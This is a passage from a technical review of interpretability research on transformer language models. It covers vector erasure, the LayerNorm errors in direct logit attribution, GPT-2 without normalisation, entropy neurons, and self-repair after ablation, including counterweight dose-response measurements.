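Janiak and colleagues next checked whether the cancellation is visible in the direct contributions. They computed contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 training samples, about 30,000 points in all. In the earlier version, the erasers' full contributions had a correlation of only −0.159 with L0H2's. The erasers also have other functions, which hide most of the relationship.

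To isolate the erasure, they ran the model with and without L0H2's output, then subtracted the erasers' outputs in the second run from those in the first. The result is the part of the erasers' output that depends on L0H2. In the revised paper, this part's direct contribution to the logit difference had a correlation of −0.702 with L0H2's, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasers cancel about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

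This is less than the 90.7% from the projections, but the projections include only what the erasers write along L0H2's vector. The logit difference also includes what they write at right angles to that vector, which can add to L0H2's contribution or subtract from it. The erasers can therefore remove almost all of a head's output, as measured by projection, while cancelling less of its contribution to the logit difference.

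An ordinary attribution table would contain only the full contributions. Their correlation is −0.159, so an analyst would have little reason to pair L0H2 with these six heads until the intervention made the pairing clear.

### Four prompts chosen to mislead

Janiak and colleagues also constructed examples meant to make L0H2's direct contribution misleading. They searched for tokens whose unembedding directions consistently align with L0H2's output, then wrote prompts for which the model ranks those tokens first.

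| Prompt | Top prediction | Second | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| "class MyClass:", then an indented "def" on a new line | `__` | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

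L0H2 makes a substantial direct contribution in favour of the top prediction on all four prompts. Janiak and colleagues replaced the input to L0H2 with each of 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and its direct contribution hardly changed. L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. On the first prompt "bottom" happens to be right, so an analyst might wrongly infer that L0H2 computed the answer from "either on the top or".

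They repeated the replacement on four other heads as controls, choosing those with the highest direct contributions on these prompts. The contributions of those heads changed drastically, so the replacement can detect when a head's contribution depends on the text. It doesn't show whether later heads also erase the control heads' output.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't contribute directly to the four predictions. This depends both on the head's contribution being constant and on the evidence that the heads in layer 2 remove most of the vector. Constancy alone isn't enough, because a head that raised the logit of "bottom" by 1 relative to "top" on every text would act as a bias, and biases count towards the final logits. Janiak and colleagues report how the replacement affects L0H2's own contribution but not how it affects the model's actual logit difference, so the size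 of the head's effect on these four answers is unknown.

They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside attribution. Varying the correct answer works well against a constant contribution. If L0H2 always favours "bottom" over "top" by 1, it contributes +1 when "bottom" is right and −1 when "top" is right, which averages to zero. A head that uses the text to find the answer contributes positively in both cases.

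### Erasing a vector and suppressing a token

L10H7 in GPT-2 Small also reverses part of what earlier heads wrote, but it does so by writing against the unembedding direction of the token they promote. The erasing heads in gelu-4l write the negative of L0H2's output vector, regardless of which tokens that vector promotes.

A head that suppresses "Mary" lowers the logit of "Mary" each time it acts, whereas an eraser's contribution to a logit has the opposite sign to the writer's. If a writer contributes −2 to a logit difference, an eraser that removes 90% of its output contributes +1.8 and appears to support the answer. An eraser can also remove a vector that has no direct effect on any logit. Direct logit attribution would then assign zero to both components, even if components in between had used the vector.

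Some neurons are harder to classify. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and reports neurons in the first half of the network that respond almost only to a few variants of one word. More than 80% of these neurons lower the logits of the words that activate them. One neuron that detects "school" raises the logits of "girl" and "boy" and lowers that of "school".

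Voita and colleagues describe this as removing information about the current token. It resembles erasure because the embedding added that information earlier and the model no longer needs it to predict the next word. But the evidence is the neurons' effects on logits, and a neuron could lower the logit of "school" without removing the vector that the embedding added. Showing erasure would require comparing the neuron's output with that vector.

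### Does it matter when the vector is removed?

The evidence from gelu-4l covers one small model and mainly one head whose output is erased, L0H2. Janiak and colleagues say that this head's function is not fully clear, though it resembles heads that carry information about position. They show that it writes a vector and that later heads remove it. They don't establish what uses the vector before its removal, or whether anything uses the freed space afterwards. The experiments therefore support the claim that erasure happens better than the claim that its purpose is memory management.

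Deleting a component's output from the residual stream after other components have read it is another way to test its direct path. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) does this in 17 small models that sort lists in two stages. Deleting the first attention block's output after the first feed-forward block had read it left at least 98.5% of predictions unchanged in every model. The attention block therefore acts almost entirely through that feed-forward block, and its direct contribution is a poor measure of its importance.

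In the second deletion, the researchers left the first feed-forward block's output in place for all later blocks, then subtracted it just before the final normalisation. At least 91% of predictions stayed the same in 12 models, but only 2% to 47% did in the other five. They concluded that the final prediction in those five models depends on the block's output.

Erasure could produce the same failure. In the example above, subtracting the writer's +4 at the end leaves the erasers' −3.6 in place, so the logit difference falls by 4 even though only 0.4 of the writer's contribution had survived. If the writer's output is deleted before the erasers run, their outputs can change too. A large effect from a late deletion therefore doesn't by itself show that the model was still using the writer's output.

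### Signs of erasure in larger models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems. Cosine similarity is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. After a few early layers, it was negative for most layers in the first half of the network. It became positive around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the measure to further models and likewise treats negative values as erasure.

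A negative cosine with the whole stream doesn't identify which component's output a layer removes. Csordás and colleagues also point out that if a layer erases one feature and writes a new one, the new one doesn't appear in this measure. In another experiment, they removed one layer's output from the input to a later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. This is similar to the patch in gelu-4l, but it measures only the size of the change, so a layer that builds on an earlier output can score as highly as one that erases it.

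Evidence from single neurons suggests that removal happens later in the network. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In all 12, the median cosine similarity between the two was positive in early layers and negative near the end, so late neurons tend to write against the direction they detect. This extends one of the original hints from 2021 to many modern models, but the evidence still comes from weights alone. It does not necessarily contradict the Llama result, because the median counts rarely active neurons as much as frequently active ones, and a layer's output on real text also includes attention.

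*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific pair of opposing writes in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few coordinates of the residual stream, mainly at the first token and at punctuation or line breaks. The values persist through most of the network until one or more late blocks add values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes them and the 62nd removes them.

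Between the early write and the late block, the extreme values make the affected positions look nearly identical after normalisation, and many heads attend to such a position by default. The matching sizes and opposite signs don't prove that the late block responds to the early one. Proving that would require an intervention like the one in gelu-4l, with the early write removed from the late block's input.

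In models with the usual design, the late blocks may be removing a by-product of that design rather than making room for new information. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. Adding a normalisation step to each block's output reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. The extreme values therefore seem to result from where the usual design places normalisation.

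## GPT-2 with and without layer normalisation

Direct logit attribution holds the final normalisation scale ρ at its value from the observed run, but removing a component would change ρ and so rescale all the other contributions. A component can therefore strongly affect a logit while contributing nothing to it directly. Several groups have measured the size of this effect in GPT-2, mostly for whole attention heads or single feed-forward neurons, and some have retrained GPT-2 models to work without normalisation.

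### Fixed scale and recomputed scale

Let u be the token's unembedding direction after the gain, γ ⊙ U_t, and let ρ′ be the scale of the residual stream without component c. With the means already subtracted from x and w_c,

direct contribution = w_c · u / ρ

direct effect = x · u / ρ − (x − w_c) · u / ρ′

Here the direct effect is the drop in the logit when component c is removed, so it is positive when c supports the token.

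Suppose the residual stream has length 6 along the token's direction and 8 at right angles to it, so its total length is 10. LayerNorm's standard deviation is this length divided by a constant, so we can use the length as the scale. The token's normalised score is then 6/10 = 0.6. Suppose also that one component wrote all of the perpendicular part and nothing else. Its direct contribution is zero, but removing it shortens the stream to 6 and raises the score to 6/6 = 1.0. Its direct effect is therefore 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, because it lowered the score by lengthening the stream.

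If a second component wrote the other part, it contributes 0.6, and removing it lowers the score to zero, so its direct effect is also 0.6. The two contributions add up to the score of 0.6, but the two direct effects add up to only 0.2. Dividing up the observed logit therefore requires direct contributions, while predicting the effect of removing one component requires direct effects. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead divides up changes in probability between layers, integrating through the normalisation rather than freezing it.

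### When the error changes a sign or a ranking

Let s be the token's logit without its constant bias terms, and let k = ρ/ρ′. The two formulas then combine into

direct effect = k × direct contribution − (k − 1) × s

If removing the component shortens the stream, k is greater than 1. If the component was erasing something, removing it can lengthen the stream and make k less than 1. The fixed scale gives the right answer when k is close to 1, unless s is very large compared with the contribution. The same formula holds for a logit difference, with s as the difference.

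The table shows three invented components in a model where the logit difference is 3.

| Component | Direct contribution | Scale after removal | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 90% of original | +1.89 |
| B | +0.2 | 90% of original | −0.11 |
| C | +0.1 | Unchanged | +0.10 |

For A, the error only slightly changes the size. For B, it changes the sign, because dividing the remaining 2.8 by 0.9 gives 3.11, which is more than the original 3. It also changes the ranking, because B contributes more than C but has a lower direct effect. These errors are most likely for small contributions from components that write long vectors.

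*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the final scale is roughly the same for all heads at one step, so it affects the size of their scores but not their ranking. This is true of the scale in the observed run, but each removal produces a new scale, so a ranking by contribution may not match a ranking by removal.

The ranking of tokens is more reliable than the ranking of components. Changing the layer normalisation scale multiplies every logit, apart from its constant terms, by the same positive number. If those terms are small, changing only the scale makes the model more or less confident without changing its top prediction.

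### Training GPT-2 to do without LayerNorm

If the scale were the same number on every text, the direct contribution and the direct effect would be identical. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, produced such a version of GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation in every LayerNorm with a fixed average, which leaves only linear operations. Changing all the layers at once damaged the model irreparably, but changing them one at a time, with a little further training after each step, worked. After about 500 million tokens of training, the altered model's loss on one dataset was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

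On another dataset the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is about the difference between models with 93 million and 117 million parameters. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, the altered model scored 29.5% and the control 30.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so the test could hardly have revealed much damage.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They first removed the normalisation before the feed-forward blocks, then the normalisation before the attention blocks, and finally the normalisation before the unembedding. To keep training stable, they added a penalty for differences in scale between token positions. The table gives the average loss on text from the Pile, a large mixed dataset, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text.

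| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Part of the increase in loss comes from fine-tuning, not from removing LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Large, the control accounts for 0.073 of the 0.081 increase. Longer training didn't close the remaining gap between the altered models and the controls.

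On the unfiltered Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 because three of the 10,000 texts contained unfamiliar tokens such as tabs. Its loss on some tokens was in the millions. LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that the unembedding receives, so the original model can't produce logits large enough for such a loss. On typical text, the altered model did nearly as well as the original.

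Later work found other ways to remove normalisation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function, which increased the loss by 0.009. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually reduced the normalisations and reached losses similar to those of Baroni and colleagues while keeping the final LayerNorm. That version doesn't help with direct logit attribution, because the error comes from the final LayerNorm. The same paper also removed the final LayerNorm, which increased the loss modestly in some settings.

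### An average error of 49%

Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with its direct effect on that logit, using GPT-2 Small and 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They reported the normalised mean absolute error, the average gap between the two divided by the average size of the direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% interval |
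|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The zero error follows from the algebra, since k is always 1 when the scale is constant. It confirms that the calculation is correct but isn't a discovery about the model. The control shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the error. The control's error is higher than the original model's, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning made attribution worse.

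An error of 49% doesn't mean that half of the contributions have the wrong sign. Baroni and colleagues don't report how often heads changed sign or rank. They do report that the gap wasn't consistently proportional to the direct effect, so the error can't be a uniform rescaling. This is because part of the gap in the formula depends on s, which is unrelated to how much the head contributed.

The error therefore also depends on the reference token. Suppose a head contributes +0.5 and its removal shrinks the scale by 1%. If s is 30, the direct effect is only +0.20. If the head instead contributes +0.5 to a logit difference of 3, the direct effect is +0.47. As the first section showed, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it would change this error. The 49% therefore applies to the correct token's logit on its own, and the error for logit differences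 could be much smaller.

### The comparison in the greater-than task

An earlier study of GPT-2 Small found much less reason for concern. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) gave the model sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. The study multiplied the outputs of heads, feed-forward blocks and single neurons by the unembedding, without normalisation, to see which years each one favoured.

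To check these results, Hanna and colleagues measured direct effects for neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 10. They replaced a neuron's output on the direct path with its output for a sentence whose starting year ended in 01, and let the final LayerNorm compute a new scale. For the three most important neurons, the pattern of favoured and disfavoured years was essentially the same as before, except in size. Replacing the ten most important neurons together gave the same result as adding up their separate direct effects. They concluded that concerns about the simpler method "are not dire", and reported that direct effects also reproduce their results for whole heads and feed-forward blocks.

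The difference in size was to be expected, because the simpler method leaves out the scale. The agreement between separate and joint replacement is more informative, because the separate effects would probably not have added up to the joint effect if the replacements had changed the scale much.

This result is compatible with the 49%. One neuron out of 3,072 in its block has little influence on the length of the stream, and replacing its output with one from a nearly identical sentence changes that length less than removing it. Hanna and colleagues also compared the neurons' effects across years, which hides any shift common to all years. Their check supports using direct contributions to read patterns across candidate tokens. It is weaker evidence about how far one token's logit would fall if a whole head were removed, and it relies on comparing heatmaps by eye.

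### Neurons that work through the scale

The perpendicular component in the worked example has counterparts in real models. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward block that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. They call these entropy neurons because the neurons change the entropy of the model's predictions.

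GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. When such a neuron becomes more active, the norm of the residual stream grows, ρ increases, and the differences between logits shrink. The model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top prediction.

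To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once with the final scale recomputed and once with it fixed. Recomputing the scale made the change much larger for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. In this test, fixing the scale is therefore a good approximation for most neurons, but a very poor one for the few that act through the scale. The contrast with the 49% may come from the unit, from using averages instead of removing activations completely, or from measuring loss, which depends only on differences between logits.

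The strongest example in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 in layer 11. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens repeated once. The model becomes very confident in the second half, because induction heads can copy what came next the first time. Capping the neuron's activation at its first-half average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less confident when it copies. The neuron's activation depends on the induction heads, since it fell nearly to its level on unrepeated text when the researchers forced three of them to attend only to the first token.

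Like L10H7, the copy-suppression head, this neuron counteracts confident copying. L10H7 lowers the copied token's logit, while the neuron shrinks all the differences between logits. A table of direct contributions therefore shows a negative term for L10H7 but almost nothing for the neuron. On web text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents much larger losses when the model is confidently wrong.

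Other neurons regulate confidence by changing the logits, so attribution can detect them. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them, in Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which partly corrects the model's tendency to favour common tokens more than their frequency justifies. Its negative contribution to a common word therefore corrects for a general bias and is not specific to that word.

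### What happens to these neurons without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm, the neurons still had large output weights and wrote mostly along directions that the unembedding ignores, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changed the loss. In the original model, replacing all three neurons' activations this way lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. When the scale is fixed, the neurons' output cannot affect the logits, as Stolfo's explanation predicts.

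The altered GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but its own interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

Losing the entropy neurons doesn't fully explain this. In the control version of GPT-2 Small, disabling the three leading neurons brought the entropy down to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. GPT-2 XL's entropy fell only from 2.396 to 2.381, less than the control's. Baroni and colleagues describe the entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL as an exception because disabling them increased the model's confidence, but the same happened in GPT-2 Medium, so it isn't clear how GPT-2 XL differed.

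Removing LayerNorm also changes other parts of the model. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 with LayerNorm, but stays between roughly 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3% after removal. The training penalty encourages similar scales at all positions, but the first token's vector also stayed short in runs without the penalty.

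An attribution can therefore be exact in the altered model but describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. Heimersheim leaves open whether findings from one model carry over to the other. He suggests that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour, since the model adapts easily to a constant scale. However, the entropy neurons show that a model can learn to work without the scale even though the original uses it.

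### Later components still respond

Removing LayerNorm makes the direct contribution equal to the direct effect, but not to the total effect. In network A from the first section, removing component 1 would still lower the logit by 6 through the direct path but by only 1 in total, because component 4's output would also change.

For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues measured performance as the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Replacing the layer-8 feed-forward block's output only on its direct path to the logits lowered this score by 14%, while replacing it only on the paths through later feed-forward blocks lowered it by 39%. For layer 10, the drops were 56% on the direct path and 16% through layer 11. A constant scale would make the direct path easier to calculate for both layers, but most of layer 8's effect passes through later feed-forward blocks.

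*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed GPT-2 Small's name mover heads on the name task while holding the scale of every LayerNorm at its value from the intact run. The backup heads still showed 81% of their usual increase, so most of their response doesn't come from the change in scale, though normalisation does account for some self-repair.

Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching without a separate run for each activation. They expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error in these estimates, because scaling the residual stream doesn't change the normalised vector, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. But on 480 prompts from the name task, removing LayerNorm didn't make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.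 The remaining errors probably come from the model's other non-linear parts, such as the softmax in the attention heads and the neurons' activation functions.

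## How opposing contributions change when a component is removed

When a researcher removes a component that supports the right answer, the answer's logit usually falls by less than the component's direct contribution. This gap between the predicted and the observed loss is self-repair. If D is the direct contribution removed and H is the loss that follows,

self-repair = D − H

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If the logit falls by only 0.2 without the head, self-repair is 0.3. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, because later components contributed less to the logit without the head. The same effect can hide suppression. Removing a head that contributes −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5, so if the logit rises by only 0.2, the measured change is smaller than the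 head's suppression.

After an ablation, the terms still add up to the model's new logit, so if the logit changes by a different amount than the removed term contributed, the remaining terms have changed. A negative term may have shrunk, a positive one may have grown, or the final normalisation may have rescaled them all. Only the first case implies that the intact model already had a negative contribution opposing the removed component. The components in this section are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, except in one study of single neurons and small parts of heads.

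### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported the first example in 2022, when they found that backup heads take over much of GPT-2 Small's name task after the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this effect again and found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise limited the drop, the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

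In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinchilla 7B when they removed whole layers on factual prompts. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They traced part of it to late feed-forward layers that erase some of what earlier layers write, and erase less when those earlier layers' output is missing.

Rushing and Nanda extended the study of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one, to individual heads and general text. They tested seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using resample ablation to remove each head and measuring the effect on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. For some heads, such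 as L20H14 in Pythia 410M, the head's contribution on a token had no clear relationship to the loss after removal.

They identified two mechanisms. The first is the final normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream. This effect is easy to isolate in Pythia, where attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel within each layer. Only the final normalisation follows a head in the last layer, so any repair of that head must come from it. For one such head, the normalisation scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was resampled, and on all of them when the output was set to zero.

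Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of the removed head's direct contribution, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%. In their discussion, they instead describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They warn that the number is only a rough indication.

The second mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, involves neurons that lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less once the head is removed. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer replaced at least 10% of one head's lost contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. The most helpful neurons differ between prompts, however. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.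 Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

### Splitting the repair in GPT-2 XL

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied self-repair because it can hide the damage that compression does to a model. They used the name task and removed retrieval heads, which do the same job as the name movers in GPT-2 Small. They then divided the gap into three parts:

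D − H = R + B + N

R is the change in the contributions of the copy-suppression heads, and B is the net change in the contributions of all other remaining heads and feed-forward blocks. R and B are calculated with the original normalisation scale, and N is the additional change due to the new scale. The equation holds by definition, apart from rounding, so the experiment measures its terms but doesn't test whether they add up.

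In GPT-2 XL, setting ten retrieval heads to zero produced 0.97 logits of repair.

| Source of repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads write less against the name | 0.32 |
| Other remaining components, net | 0.51 |
| Final normalisation, as the remainder | About 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 before the ablation and by only 0.09 afterwards, a repair of 0.32. They can repair at most another 0.09 unless they start to support the name. When twenty or more heads were removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as the copy-suppression heads. Normalisation never added more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the loss when more than about 140 heads were removed.

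The 0.51 may include weakened negative contributions as well as new support for the answer, because B covers everything outside the removed heads and the identified copy-suppression heads. For instance, if a feed-forward block goes from −0.6 to −0.2, B rises by 0.4 although the block's contribution is still negative. The anti-erasing neurons that Rushing and Nanda describe would also be counted in B. Weaker negative contributions therefore account for at least 0.32 of the 0.97.

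### Different sources in different Pythia models

Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough retrieval output from each model to reduce the direct contribution by roughly 0.8 logits, then measured the response on 2,000 new prompts. Positive values in the middle columns offset the loss, and a negative loss means the model favoured the correct name more strongly than before the removal.

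| Model | Removed | Suppression heads | Other heads | Feed-forward | Normalisation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.17 | −0.01 | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | +1.11 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | +0.75 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.58 |

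The three smaller models repair all of the damage, while the three larger ones repair less than half. Weaker suppression supplies most of the repair in the 410M model but none in the 1B model, where other heads supply nearly all of it. Some of this contrast may come from how Gupta and colleagues labeled the heads. They counted two suppression heads in every model, although only one in the 410M model met their threshold.

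Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot the answer and then correct it, so removing a component can release more suppression. In the four smallest models, the logit lens shows the logit difference rising above its final value in the middle layers and then falling. The copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by 1.1 logits in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. The overshoot depends on the reference token, however. When the correct name was compared with the average of all other tokens instead of the repeated name, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models.

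Some repair in the larger models is also effective even though the net response is small. In the 12B model, the other heads changed by a net 0.07 logits, but holding 34 of them at their original outputs increased the loss by 0.30. These 34 heads may help while others do harm, or they may help mainly through later components. Gupta and colleagues didn't test how much of the response cancels out in the net figure.

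In another intervention, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, so the rest of the model still received it. The copy-suppression heads wrote less against the name, but the backup heads hardly changed. The backup heads must respond to some wider change in the model, not just to losing the retrieval heads' output from their own input.

Repair can also occur when heads are damaged but still active. When Gupta and colleagues deliberately rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia 410M poorly, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

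### Setting a dose instead of deleting

An ablation measures a model at only two points, before and after. Two points can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is proportional and has a single explanation. They tested this by gradually varying the strength of a signal.

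Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The margin was the average logit of the correct answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average for the wrong answer. A few neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a large part of this margin: one in Llama 3 8B, and two each in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

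Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between the two. The dose λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m + λ (a − a′) / 2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation is midway between its normal value and the partner's, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has the partner's activation, so its signal favors the wrong answer.

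Suppose the neuron's activation is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 5, so for the true statement, doses of 1, 0 and −1 set the activation to 8, 5 and 2. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of about −1.7. This reverses the signal instead of removing it, and does so more strongly than the partner's own activation would. For the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of about +1.7, which strengthens the correct signal. Zero ablation therefore has opposite effects in the two runs, even if an experimenter thinks of both as "the model without this neuron".

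Mean ablation gives a dose of zero here if the neuron's average is 5. On another pair, with activations of 6.5 and 5.5, the same average gives the statement with 6.5 a dose of −2, because the two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes up to 5.1 for mean ablation in their data. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements is roughly equivalent to choosing at random whether to keep the signal or reverse it.

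This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, but it is hard to test on their data. The dose depends on having a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and ordinary web text doesn't come in such pairs.

### Measuring a response inside the altered model

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other parts of the model responded to each dose. They worked with directions, a term that covers single feed-forward neurons and single output channels of heads, as well as directions obtained by decomposing a head's or block's output weights. Each direction has a fixed output vector that the model multiplies by an activation. The measurement nests one intervention inside another:

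1. Set the core to dose λ on a statement and record the margin.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement, where it moves the activation the opposite way from the midpoint, and record the direction's activation there.
3. Return to the first statement with its dosed core, give the direction the activation from step 2, and record the margin again.

The fall in the margin between steps 1 and 3 is the direction's contribution E at that dose. The direction supports the correct answer if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative. Both margins come from runs with the same altered core, so any change that the core alone makes to the margin cancels out. E is a total effect, so a direction can have a large E even if its direct contribution is zero.

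### The law and a worked example

Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, Ahmad and colleagues describe the contribution by a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution from information that doesn't depend on the core. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. A direction with negative γ opposes the signal and is called a counterweight, while one with positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay.

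The table shows an invented counterweight with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5.

| Dose λ | Core signal | Contribution E |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.3 |
| +½ | Halved | −0.05 |
| 0 | Removed | +0.2 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.7 |

An experimenter who compared only the intact model with the model after the signal's removal would see a component go from opposing the answer to supporting it, and could easily mistake this for the component switching on to compensate. The direction responds to the core with the same slope of −0.5 in every row, and its opposition disappears because there is less signal to oppose.

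In the second row, where the signal is at half strength, the line predicts that the direction contributes −0.05. With a true switch, the contribution would stay at −0.3 until the signal was completely gone.

A relay with own = 0.2 and γ = +0.5 would fall from +0.7 to +0.2 when the signal disappears. Relays therefore add to the loss, and the net repair depends on the balance between the two kinds.

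### Testing the law

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that come after the core. They chose the directions from the weights alone, keeping those whose output strongly promotes or suppresses a word related to truth or falsity. Of the 81, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio is weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the directions were selected for their effect on words about truth.

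The count of 68 out of 81 directions that follow the law is slightly misleading, because the test for inclusion checked only the slope, so a direction with a clearly curved response could pass. The evidence for a straight line comes from held-out doses. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% of the variation at these doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, 90% in Qwen and 91% in Llama.

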